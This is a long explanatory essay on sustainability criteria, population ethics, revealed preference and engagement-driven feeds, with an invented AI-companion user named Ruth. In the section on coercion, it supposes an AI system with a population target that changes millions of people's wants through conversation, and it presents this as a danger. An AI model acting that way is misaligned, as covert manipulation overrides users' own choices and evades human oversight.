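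One commenter on Dearnaley's proposal objected that evolved morality is largely loyalty to one's own tribe. Dearnaley answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. It does, but people have to work that out by thinking about consequences, and many have not.

### A test from economics

Economists have developed versions of the view that don't rely on evolution. In 1987 a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". This is a good slogan, but it doesn't settle whether a government may use up its oil.

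Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Are We Consuming Too Much?*, made the idea precise. They define social welfare at time t as

V(t) = ∫ U(C(s)) · e^(−δ(s−t)) ds, from s = t to infinity

Here C(s) is everything society consumes at time s, U is the social worth of that consumption, and δ is the rate at which future worth is discounted. Economists often recommend the path that maximizes V today. Sustainability, as Arrow and colleagues define it, instead requires that V not fall over time.

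Suppose a society can choose between two futures. Stream A gives everyone a wellbeing of 10 for 50 generations and 0 after that. Stream B gives everyone 6 forever. Let each generation count for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. B then scores 6, and A scores

10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 9.95

Anyone who only maximises V will choose A. But A fails the sustainability test at the second generation, which has only 49 good generations left, counting its own, so V is slightly lower. By the 43rd generation, with eight good ones left, V has fallen below the 6 that B would have provided.

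Governments can apply the test without forecasting the whole future. V holds steady or rises only if society maintains its productive base, which includes buildings and machines, people's skills, and natural resources. Arrow and colleagues multiply the change in each asset by a price that reflects what one more unit would add to V, and call the sum genuine investment. In their estimates for roughly 1970 to 2001, it averaged about 9 percent of GDP in the United States and minus 7 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, where new buildings and education did not make up for the oil and gas that countries extracted. These figures assume that one asset can replace another, but a new school doesn't help a farmer whose water hole has dried up.

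A society can pass this test and still be a bad place to live. For example, if everyone had a wellbeing of 1 forever, V would never fall. A society that passes the test now may also fail it later, and if a country depends heavily enough on resources that run out, it may have no sustainable path.

### Counting the very long run

In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky objected to ranking futures by a discounted sum because it produces a dictatorship of the present. In the example, all the generations after the 50th together have only about half a percent of the total weight. If 10 is the highest possible level of wellbeing, nothing that happened to them could make B score higher than A. Yet a factor of 0.9 per generation is a discount rate of only about 0.4 percent a year, which Arrow and colleagues would count as low.

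She thought it equally wrong to consider only the very long run. A future with 0 for a million generations and 7 for ever after would then beat B, which would make the future a dictator. She therefore proposed two axioms, which she had introduced a year earlier in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*: neither the present nor the future may dictate the ranking. For streams of wellbeing that settle down to a constant level, her criterion can take the form

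W = (1 − θ) × (discounted sum) + θ × (long-run level)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. A's long-run level is 0, so it scores 9.95 × (1 − θ). B scores 6 whatever θ is. B therefore wins once θ exceeds about 0.4.

Chichilnisky proved that, under some technical conditions, every ranking that satisfies both axioms combines a discounted sum with a term for the very long run. The axioms don't determine θ, however, and in this example the choice between A and B depends only on whether θ is above or below 0.4.

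The criterion can also lead to endless postponement. If worn-out farmland keeps everyone at 5.5, one generation could restore the land by dropping to 0, and everyone after it would live at 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sacrifice subtracts 5.5 from the discounted sum and the later gains add only 4.5, so the sum is always higher if the next generation restores the land. The long-run term is higher if some generation restores it, but it's the same whichever generation does. Every date is therefore worse than the one after it, yet never restoring the land is worse than restoring it at some distant date, so no plan is best.

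In the renewable-resource model that Chichilnisky studied, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. She cites evidence that people's rates do fall, from 15 percent or more a year for the next few years to about 2 percent for projects a century away. But if each generation starts again with a high rate for its own near future, it may refuse the sacrifice that its grandparents planned for it, which would be time inconsistency across generations.

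Life on Earth will end one day, which would make the long-run level of every stream 0. Chichilnisky replies that her criterion is still a useful guide, because in her model the best plan that treats all generations equally over a long but finite future spends most of that time near the highest level that could last forever.

In *Avoiding extinction* (2009), she showed that her criterion is equivalent to maximising discounted utility subject to a constraint that ensures long-run survival. This form is easier to use for an AI system. People may have what they want now, as long as they do not destroy what later generations need to survive.

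### Sustaining how many people?

Neither approach settles how large a population should be. Chichilnisky sets population growth aside, saying it makes "an explosive mix" with utilitarian analysis. Arrow and colleagues suggest treating population as another asset with its own price, but note that the choice between total and average welfare matters "hugely" for their test. Using an average, they found that some poor regions were failing the test because their wealth per head was falling.

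Suppose a world of 10 billion people at wellbeing level 6 shrinks to 5 billion at level 8. Average wellbeing rises, but total wellbeing falls from 60 billion to 40 billion. Both worlds could last forever, so sustainability doesn't help us choose between them.

On the total view, the larger world is better because it contains more wellbeing. The same reasoning would favour 70 billion people at level 1 over 10 billion at level 6. Parfit called a more extreme version the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population with excellent lives, some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better.

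The average view avoids that result and favours the smaller world. But it implies that if everybody lived at level 8, adding a child at level 7 would make the world worse, even if she harmed nobody and was glad to be alive.

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so on these views a smaller population is no loss in itself. It matters only through its effects on people who do exist, such as pensioners with fewer workers to support them. Many people find this attractive because they think we should make people happy but have no comparable reason to create happy people.

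Parfit's non-identity problem makes that view hard to combine with concern for sustainability. In one of his examples, a society can conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the choice changes whom people meet and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive would never have existed if the society had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources was not worse for them, and it seems to have been worse for nobody.

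Parfit thought the society would still be making a bad choice. We can say so if we compare how well people live in each future, whoever they are. This works when both futures contain the same number of people. When the numbers differ, we again have to choose between total and average wellbeing, or find another principle.

### Would depopulation be bad?

In a review of *After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that birth rates below replacement are perhaps the simplest and most probable risk of human extinction. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If the trend described in the book continued, the total would never exceed 150 billion, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

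Chappell's first argument is that other people are useful to us. Ideas don't get used up, so more people can mean more discoveries for everyone. In 1978, doctors in Colombia developed a way to keep small newborns warm by holding them against their mothers' skin, and the method now saves babies in India. He also denies that a shrinking population would help the climate much. Emissions have to fall to zero within decades, long before the population could shrink much, and once they reach zero, the number of people doesn't affect them.

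Chappell's second argument is that good lives have value in themselves. He asks readers to imagine that half the people they love had never existed. In that world they would not miss anyone, but in the actual world they are surely right to be glad that those people exist. He sees no reason to feel differently about strangers.

Alfredo Parra replied that by the same reasoning he should be sad not to have twice as many friends, and he isn't. He added that doubling the population would double the number of people with depression, from 280 million to 560 million, and the number in prison camps and war zones. His reply shows how much Chappell's argument depends on most lives being good, though it doesn't refute the argument if they are. The effect on animals makes the total even less certain, since a larger population would probably eat more factory-farmed chickens and leave less room for wild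 animals, whose lives may be good or bad.

Kevin Kuruc, who helped with the research for the book, raised a subtler problem. Suppose that after 200 billion lives' worth of progress, people will invent something that destroys them. A larger population would reach that point sooner, and the same number of people would live in the end. Kuruc did not think the real world was certain to work like this, and he still leaned towards Chappell's side. The argument from ideas is also weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of research, though Chappell would not risk civilisation by relying on them to fill the gap.

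Others doubted that low birth rates could cause extinction, because groups with large families would make up a growing share of the population. Chappell answered that birth rates are falling in those groups too. He also worried that only illiberal groups might keep growing, so that much of what he values in human culture would disappear even if humans survived. His case against a long, steep decline is strong for people who accept the total view, and reasonable for anyone who thinks a shrinking society would make its remaining members poorer. But it gives little reason for concern to people who expect the smaller world to be comfortable and stable.

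Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes another reason to want humanity to last. Some philosophers think we should preserve valuable things that already exist, and that humanity is one of them. They can regret extinction without wanting as many people as possible, much as someone can want to save a language without wanting everybody to speak it. Mogensen also notes that even Parfit, who tended to be hopeful, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

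### An experiment with future generations

People find it hard to share with future generations even when everyone knows how much can be taken without exhausting the supply. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014) with a game in which each group of five people represented one generation. The first group had a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another generation.

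When members decided individually, 68 percent cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer, but in most groups a minority still ruined the pool. Only 4 of the 18 pools due to go on to a second generation survived the first. Two survived the second, and none was left for the fourth.

The researchers then had each group vote, and every member received the median of the five proposed amounts. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Much of the difference comes from how many cooperators a group needs for its pool to survive. If cooperators always take 10 and the others take 20, a group needs five cooperators without voting but only three with it. When 68 percent of people cooperate, a random group has about a 15 percent chance of containing five cooperators and an 81 percent chance of containing at least three. Voting also reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would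 not, and the share of cooperators rose to 88 percent.

The vote had to bind everyone to sustain the pool. In another version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the participants' decisions and found that 1.5 percent of pools would last 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent under the full one.

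This is good evidence that people can want a sustainable outcome and still fail to get it by choosing separately. It also suggests a weakness in AI systems that each serve one user, since they would help people choose separately, as in the game without a vote. But the game differs from decisions about having children. The players knew exactly how much they could take, and their choices didn't affect how many people came next, whereas people don't all agree on the right birth rate. A binding vote on births would also control what people do with their bodies, which a vote on fishing limits does not.

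### Lasting, good and compulsory

A good way of life may not last. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, practised celibacy and relied on converts and adopted children for new members. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Celibacy was a major cause of this decline, but that doesn't show that the Shakers lived badly or that somebody should have talked them out of their vows. Harmful practices can also last a long time, as slavery did for thousands of years.

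Defenders of sustainability can accept both examples if they use sustainability only to rule outcomes out. A future in which nobody can live is a bad target even if getting there is pleasant, but people still need another way to choose among the futures that can last. The example of the Shakers suggests that even this limited rule should apply to humanity as a whole, not to every group within it.

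The danger of coercion is more serious. In 1966, Romania's government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and many women died after illegal abortions. China later used forced abortions and sterilisations to lower its birth rate. Both governments thought they were protecting the country's future. Spears and Geruso reject coercion, and Chappell argues that nothing in his view supports it. It would be good if more people donated a kidney, but nobody has a duty to, and the state may not take one.

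This answer is right about people, who usually understand that a worthy goal doesn't justify every means, but a designer can't assume that an AI system will understand this. If the system's only aim were to keep the population steady, the easiest method might be to change what millions of people want, one conversation at a time, without forcing anyone. Sustainability doesn't limit what the system may do to people, so those limits have to come from somewhere else, such as Mill's defence of individual choice.

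### Ruth as one of millions

By this standard, nothing is wrong with Ruth's life. A population could stay the same size forever with a quarter of its women childless if the others averaged 2.8 births each, but in the invented case they have only two. After ten generations, the population would be less than 4 percent of its original size, so the pattern can't continue indefinitely, even if every life in it goes well.

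Ruth's high ratings are therefore not enough to justify a product that millions of people use. The companion's maker should find out whether the product affects how many children they have. The companion should also remind Ruth of her plan when she is 33. Mill and Christiano would want that for her sake, and the next generation is a further reason to do it. To justify nudging a woman who has never mentioned children, the maker would need to show that a smaller population would be worse, which requires a view about total and average wellbeing that many of its users reject.

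A shrinking population also does not have to recover at once. It could fall by half, level off and last as long as a larger one. The birth rate would have to return to replacement level at some point, but each generation could leave that to the next, just as each could leave its children to restore the farmland.

If an assembly decided that companions should ask about long-term plans, the rule would need to cover every company. Otherwise, users who found the questions annoying could switch to a companion that never asked, and the companies that followed the rule would lose customers without changing much.

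## Do words and choices show what a person wants?

Even if a rule made every AI companion ask about long-term plans, the companion would still have to decide what to do with the answers. Ruth might say on Sunday that she wants to go out more, then stay in and talk to her companion every evening that week. An AI system has to work out what she wants from her words and her choices, which conflict here.

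### Preference as a summary of choice

Economists have mostly treated choices as evidence of what people want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, because nobody could reliably measure the satisfaction they got from it. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. To be consistent, she should not buy coffee on another day when she could afford the tea. As long as her choices are consistent in ways like this, an economist can write down a ranking of her options that reproduces them.

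Older theories took preferences as given and derived choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a person's preference ranking as a formal description of them. This appeals to anyone building an AI system, because the system can record what people click and buy but not what they feel. Purchases also have an advantage over survey answers, because shoppers are spending their own money.

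Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choices also reflect a person's beliefs, habits and obligations. Harsanyi's patient asks for the wrong medicine because of a false belief. A commuter may take the same bus every morning without ever comparing it with the train. A guest may politely finish a plate of cabbage she detests, and an AI that inferred she liked it would serve her more.

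According to Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, some modern followers of Samuelson consider Sen's criticism innocuous. If a preference is only a summary of choices, the guest does prefer the cabbage, but this doesn't imply that she enjoys it. That is a fair defence for an economist who wants to forecast cabbage sales, but it doesn't help an AI cook her a dinner she will like.

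Twenty years later, Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, attacked the idea of consistency too. Suppose a guest follows the sensible rule of not taking the last apple from a fruit bowl. She takes nothing when one apple is left, but takes one when two are left. Her choices look contradictory to someone who doesn't know the rule, since she chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

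### One snack, three eaters

One might hope that an AI could solve the problem by watching for long enough, since the polite guest will eventually eat alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that in general it cannot. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from her behaviour. They describe a person as a pair. Her reward function, R, scores each action by how well it serves her goals. Her planner, p, is the procedure that turns those goals into behaviour, including all her skills and biases. The AI sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that fits:

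p(R) = π

Suppose Ruth takes some crisps from a table that also holds an apple. At least three pairs fit.

| Eater | Score for crisps | Score for apple | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher score |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower score |
| Impulsive eater | 0 | 1 | Takes crisps whenever they are within reach |

The enthusiast likes crisps, the contrarian hates them, and the impulsive eater wants to be healthy. To help, an AI should pass the enthusiast the bowl, take it away from the contrarian, and move it to another room for the impulsive eater.

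Moving the bowl wouldn't settle which of them Ruth is. If she takes the apple once the crisps are out of reach, she may be impulsive, or she may be an enthusiast who only likes crisps that are close at hand. That would be an odd taste, but it fits her behaviour. The theorem applies even to an AI that already knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

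If an AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function it can't rule out under which its mistake would be at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description. On this measure, the enthusiast and the contrarian are almost equally simple. A programmer can turn one into the other, without changing the behaviour, by adding a little code that reverses the sign of every score and tells the planner to minimise instead of maximise.

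The simplest explanations of Ruth's behaviour are empty. One is that she has no goals and just does what she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and her only goal at each moment is to do whatever she is about to do. A person's planner and goals together determine her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, and these explanations are almost as simple as that. A realistic account of Ruth would be much more complex. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good model of a human planner would need to include the size of every such bias.

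Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because someone who already knew the right description of Ruth could invent a language that expressed it in a single symbol.

### Assumptions that give an answer

People routinely guess each other's goals and often agree on what they are, so the theorem can't mean the task is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI will need some too.

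The most common assumption is that people tend to choose what they value more, apart from random slips. This model of choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, rules out the contrarian. But it also tends to rule out the impulsive eater, since someone who reaches for the crisps nine times out of ten does not seem to be slipping at random. To recognise her, the AI must also assume that people can make the same mistake repeatedly. Researchers have written programs that estimate a person's short-sightedness and her preferences together, but a programmer has to specify which kinds of mistake to look for.

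Ruth could also say that she wants to eat better. But talking is behaviour too, and a planner can produce politeness, boasting or self-deception as easily as snacking. An AI that believes her is assuming, often reasonably, that she is being candid and knows her own mind.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he will. She makes the same move either way, but reaches it by different steps. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code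 could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, somebody would first have to work out which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

A psychologist can test the factual assumptions, such as whether moving the bowl changes what Ruth eats, but no experiment can establish that the effect is a bias rather than part of what she enjoys about crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also cite evidence that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that the order of questions affects how people describe their values.

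The serious disagreement is over whether people who choose crisps are enthusiasts or impulsive eaters, since in practice nobody will build an AI on the theory that people hate everything they choose. A company that sells crisps has a strong interest in believing they are enthusiasts.

### Planning one thing and doing another

Economists have a fairly precise model of one kind of impulsiveness. It gives the value that a person now places on a series of future benefits as

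U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what she gets immediately, u₁ is what she gets one period later, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which reduces a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. The factor β, unrelated to the β in the model of random slips, reduces all later benefits by the same proportion. If β is below 1, she favors immediate benefits beyond ordinary impatience.

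Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1. On Monday a woman can plan to receive 5 on Tuesday or 8 on Wednesday. Both are in the future, so they are worth 3 and 4.8 to her, and she plans to wait for the 8. On Tuesday the 5 is immediate and counts in full, while the 8 is still worth only 4.8, so she takes the 5. Her choice changed only because the day did, which makes this a case of time inconsistency.

Suppose another woman has no special weakness for the present (β is 1) but is generally very impatient (δ is 0.6). On Tuesday she also compares 5 with 4.8 and takes the 5. But on Monday she valued the options at 3 and 2.88, so she already planned to do this. An AI that watched only on Tuesday couldn't tell the two women apart. The first might thank it for offering to hold the money until Wednesday, but the second would be annoyed.

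The model can also explain why people abandon diets, even though they would eat an apple or a chocolate bar at the same time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, imagine a healthy choice that gives a benefit of 25 immediately and 200 later, and an unhealthy one that gives 100 immediately and 100 later. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, a person choosing one period ahead prefers the healthy option, which is worth 112.5 to them against 100 for the unhealthy one. When the time comes to eat, they prefer the unhealthy option, which is now worth 150 against 125.

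Researchers tested this on 200 people who worked in Amsterdam. They promised each person a free snack at a set time the following week and asked which one they would want. The options were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. A week later, they asked what each person wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier answer. About 51 percent had picked something unhealthy in advance, and about 83 percent did on the day. Roughly 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Random changes of mind would have produced similar numbers of switches in each direction.

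Unexpected hunger can't explain most of this. Some participants made both choices just after lunch, when they were equally full, and the share who picked an unhealthy snack still rose from 26 percent to about 70 percent. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) describes a later Dutch study with a smaller effect, in which about half the participants intended to choose fruit and 27 percent switched to a sweet snack. People may also tell a researcher they would choose fruit because it sounds better.

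A plan may not show what a person really wants, because it can also reflect a passing want. Appetite affected the plans too. Among people who were going to get their snack just after lunch, 26 percent planned to have an unhealthy one if they were asked just after eating, and 44 percent if they were asked late in the afternoon, when most were hungry. The hungry people were choosing for a time when they would be full.

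### Whose ranking counts?

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that favors neither a person's plans nor her later choices. Under this rule, one option is better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. In the example with β at 0.6, the woman plans to wait for 8 but then takes 5, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. If the smaller reward were 4, she would choose to wait on both Monday (4.8 against 2.4) and Tuesday (4.8 against 4), so the rule would rank waiting as better for her.

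The rule is careful, but it doesn't settle the cases people argue about. To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to ignore choices that a person made when she misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. But someone who eats crisps instead of the apple she planned to have understands her options, so this exception doesn't apply to her choice.

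Many behavioural economists go further and discount any choice they attribute to faulty reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and criticise it for assuming an inner rational agent, a criticism Sugden repeats in his later book. A customer might choose cake because the cafeteria has put it at the front of the counter. She could know all about calories and the cafeteria's tricks, and still want the cake because it is in front of her. She would have made no mistake in logic, so correcting her reasoning wouldn't reveal how much she "really" wants it.

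*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is about how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. An economist could look for a set of preferences that fit together without claiming that some inner agent already holds them. This is a good answer to the charge that preference purification relies on bad psychology. But the cafeteria customer could make her preferences consistent by giving up either her diet or cake, and consistency gives no reason to choose one over the other.

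### Tying one's own hands

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When somebody restricts her own future choices like this, an economist doesn't have to decide which of her selves is in charge, because her present self has tried to control her later one. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) looked for such behaviour at a rural bank in the Philippines.

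Researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank and divided them at random into groups. The bank offered 710 of them a new savings account, and 202 (28 percent) accepted. A customer who opened one chose a date or an amount of money and could not withdraw anything until she reached it, except in an emergency such as illness or a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so a customer who never expected to be tempted to withdraw her money early would have had no reason to want it.

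After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group that could be offered the account than in a group that the bank left alone. This average includes people who turned the account down. The amounts were small, about 8 dollars per person, but many customers had saved little to begin with. In the survey, Ashraf and colleagues had also asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different times. Women who were more patient about the distant future than about the present were more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar pattern, but it might have been due to chance.

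This is better evidence of an inner conflict than a snack survey, because people gave up access to their own money. It is much less informative about the 72 percent who refused. Some presumably had no trouble saving, while others had trouble and didn't know it. Some customers may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives more than from themselves.

People can also choose the wrong restriction. *When Commitment Fails*, by the economist Anett John, describes another Philippine experiment, in which customers promised to make regular deposits and set their own penalty for missing them. More than half broke the agreement. A system that enforced whatever limits people set for themselves would have charged those customers for a mistake in planning.

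Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, applied similar methods to social media in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to use social media less for a limited time, and those people went on using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the use was partly habit. They also let people set optional limits on their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. By fitting an economic model to the results, they estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

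That figure is high enough to cast doubt on treating time spent on an app as proof that people want to spend it. By the same estimate, self-control problems don't explain the other two-thirds or so of use, which an AI should hesitate to take away. The figure is estimated from a model rather than measured directly, and the model counts use as a problem when it goes against what people want for themselves at other times. Allcott and colleagues found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so the limits they set may be too loose.

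### Why engagement misleads

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an example to explain why people regret the time they spend online. A party host refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper supposes that a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay.

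In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each is worth v to her on average, and she could get W by doing something else with the time. After each item, the chance that she still wants to see more is q. There is also a chance, p, that an item draws her on to the next one before she has thought about whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. A session therefore has a part that she wants and a tail in which she would rather leave but keeps scrolling. On average,

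items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The feeds in the last two rows both keep her for ten items, but one is the best in the table and the other is no better than not having the app. The platform can't tell which it has built by measuring how long she stays. If it makes the feed any more moreish than in the fourth row, she will expect to be worse off for opening the app and will give it up. The platform would see steady use until it suddenly lost her as a customer.

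Moreishness is not always bad. If gripping items are also better, the user may gain from both qualities for a while. A platform also has evidence other than session length. In the model, the thoughtful side of the user decides whether to open the app, so her return visits are better evidence of what she wants than her scrolling is.

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the user's forward-looking side as the one with her actual preferences. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption seems right for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it, but less so for someone whose sensible side never lets her enjoy anything.

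### Two ways to rank a feed

If people's behaviour is a misleading guide to what they want to see, a platform could ask them instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two approaches on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and reposts. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

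The posts that Twitter's algorithm chose were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the most recent posts. Participants liked them very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones less than the recent political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer, so at least for politics it seems to have followed what people did rather than what they said they preferred.

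Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts she said she most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, and it made readers happier. Its serious drawback was that it was less partisan mostly because it had fewer posts from the other side. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards her opponents. The feed people asked for was more pleasant partly because it rarely contradicted them.

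They also tried breaking ties between equally popular posts in favour of those without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more posts from their own side. It seems a sensible compromise, but the researchers, not the participants, decided that hostility was bad. The third feed was also only simulated from about twenty posts per person, half of them picked by the algorithm. People might have asked for polite posts from the other side if they had had more to choose from.

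Later research suggests that "engagement" combines very different kinds of choices. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and measured which values appeared in their feeds. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go slightly against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

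Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people also reply to argue. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues had few replies to study and have not shown that arguing causes the mismatch. Still, people follow, like and reply for different reasons, and a system that adds these choices together will produce a signal that users did not intend to send.

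### What an AI could find out

Words and choices can be evidence of "what we want" under several readings of that phrase, but each reading requires its own kind of data and assumptions.

| What the AI wants to know | Useful data | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth wants right now | A choice between options she can see | She understands them and isn't just being polite or following habit |
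| What she plans | Choices made in advance, and limits she sets for herself | The plan isn't itself a passing mood |
| What she prefers whenever she is asked | Options that she picks both in advance and at the time | She never misunderstood them |
| What she would prefer on reflection | Her judgement after she has the facts and has tried the options | She is candid, and the experience hasn't changed what she cares about |

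Wellbeing is not in the table because measuring it with any of these data requires a theory of what makes a life go well. A companion's nightly ratings belong in the first row, no matter how many its maker collects.

Experiments could settle much of the rest. Suppose Ruth's companion let her set a limit of one hour an evening, then asked her about it at different times of day, and again after a month. If she renewed the limit every time, hardly anyone would deny that she wanted it. If she set it every morning and cancelled it every night, more data would only confirm that she was divided. The companion could ask her which choice should count, but her answer might also depend on whether it asked in the morning or at night.

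In that case the designer has to make a choice and defend it. A modest option would be to follow the morning's limit but let Ruth cancel it after a short delay. This gives her plan some weight and does her little harm if the plan was wrong. She can also complain about the arrangement and change it the next day.

This works because the evenings repeat, so Ruth can try a month with a limit and a month without one, and compare them. She can't test having children this way, because she can't try it for a month and then stop.

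## Are falling birth rates what people want?

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. To find out whether people want small families, researchers compare what large numbers of people plan, what they do and what they say afterwards. People may be unable to have as many children as they want, or they may want fewer than people used to. It is also possible that each person chooses sensibly in circumstances that everyone else's choices have made worse. An AI system trying to help would have to do something different in each case.

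### The figures

Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 around 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). In a release on the same projections, the United Nations (2024) expected the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

The UN's projection of 2.23 births per woman for 2026 may be too high. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the UN has not caught up with recent falls in countries such as Egypt and Mexico. They estimate 2.19 or less, just under the 2.20 they think the world needs to replace itself. Their replacement rate is above the usual 2.1 because child mortality is still high in some countries. They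 expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

The gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is smaller than the likely error in the data, but the direction is fairly clear. Between 2015 and 2024, the UN cut its population projection for 2100 by a billion people. Many of the lowest fertility rates are now in countries that are not rich, such as Thailand (0.87) and Colombia (1.01).

A population can keep growing for decades after births fall below replacement. If a couple with four living parents has one child, the family grows from six people to seven, and it shrinks only when the grandparents die. After that the decline compounds. At 1.4 births per woman and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is 1.4/2.1, or two-thirds, as large as the one before. After five generations, or roughly 150 years, the newest generation is

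(2/3)⁵ = 32/243 ≈ 13%

of the original size. This isn't a forecast, because no country's birth rate has ever stayed the same for 150 years. It only shows that a rate of 1.4 can't continue forever.

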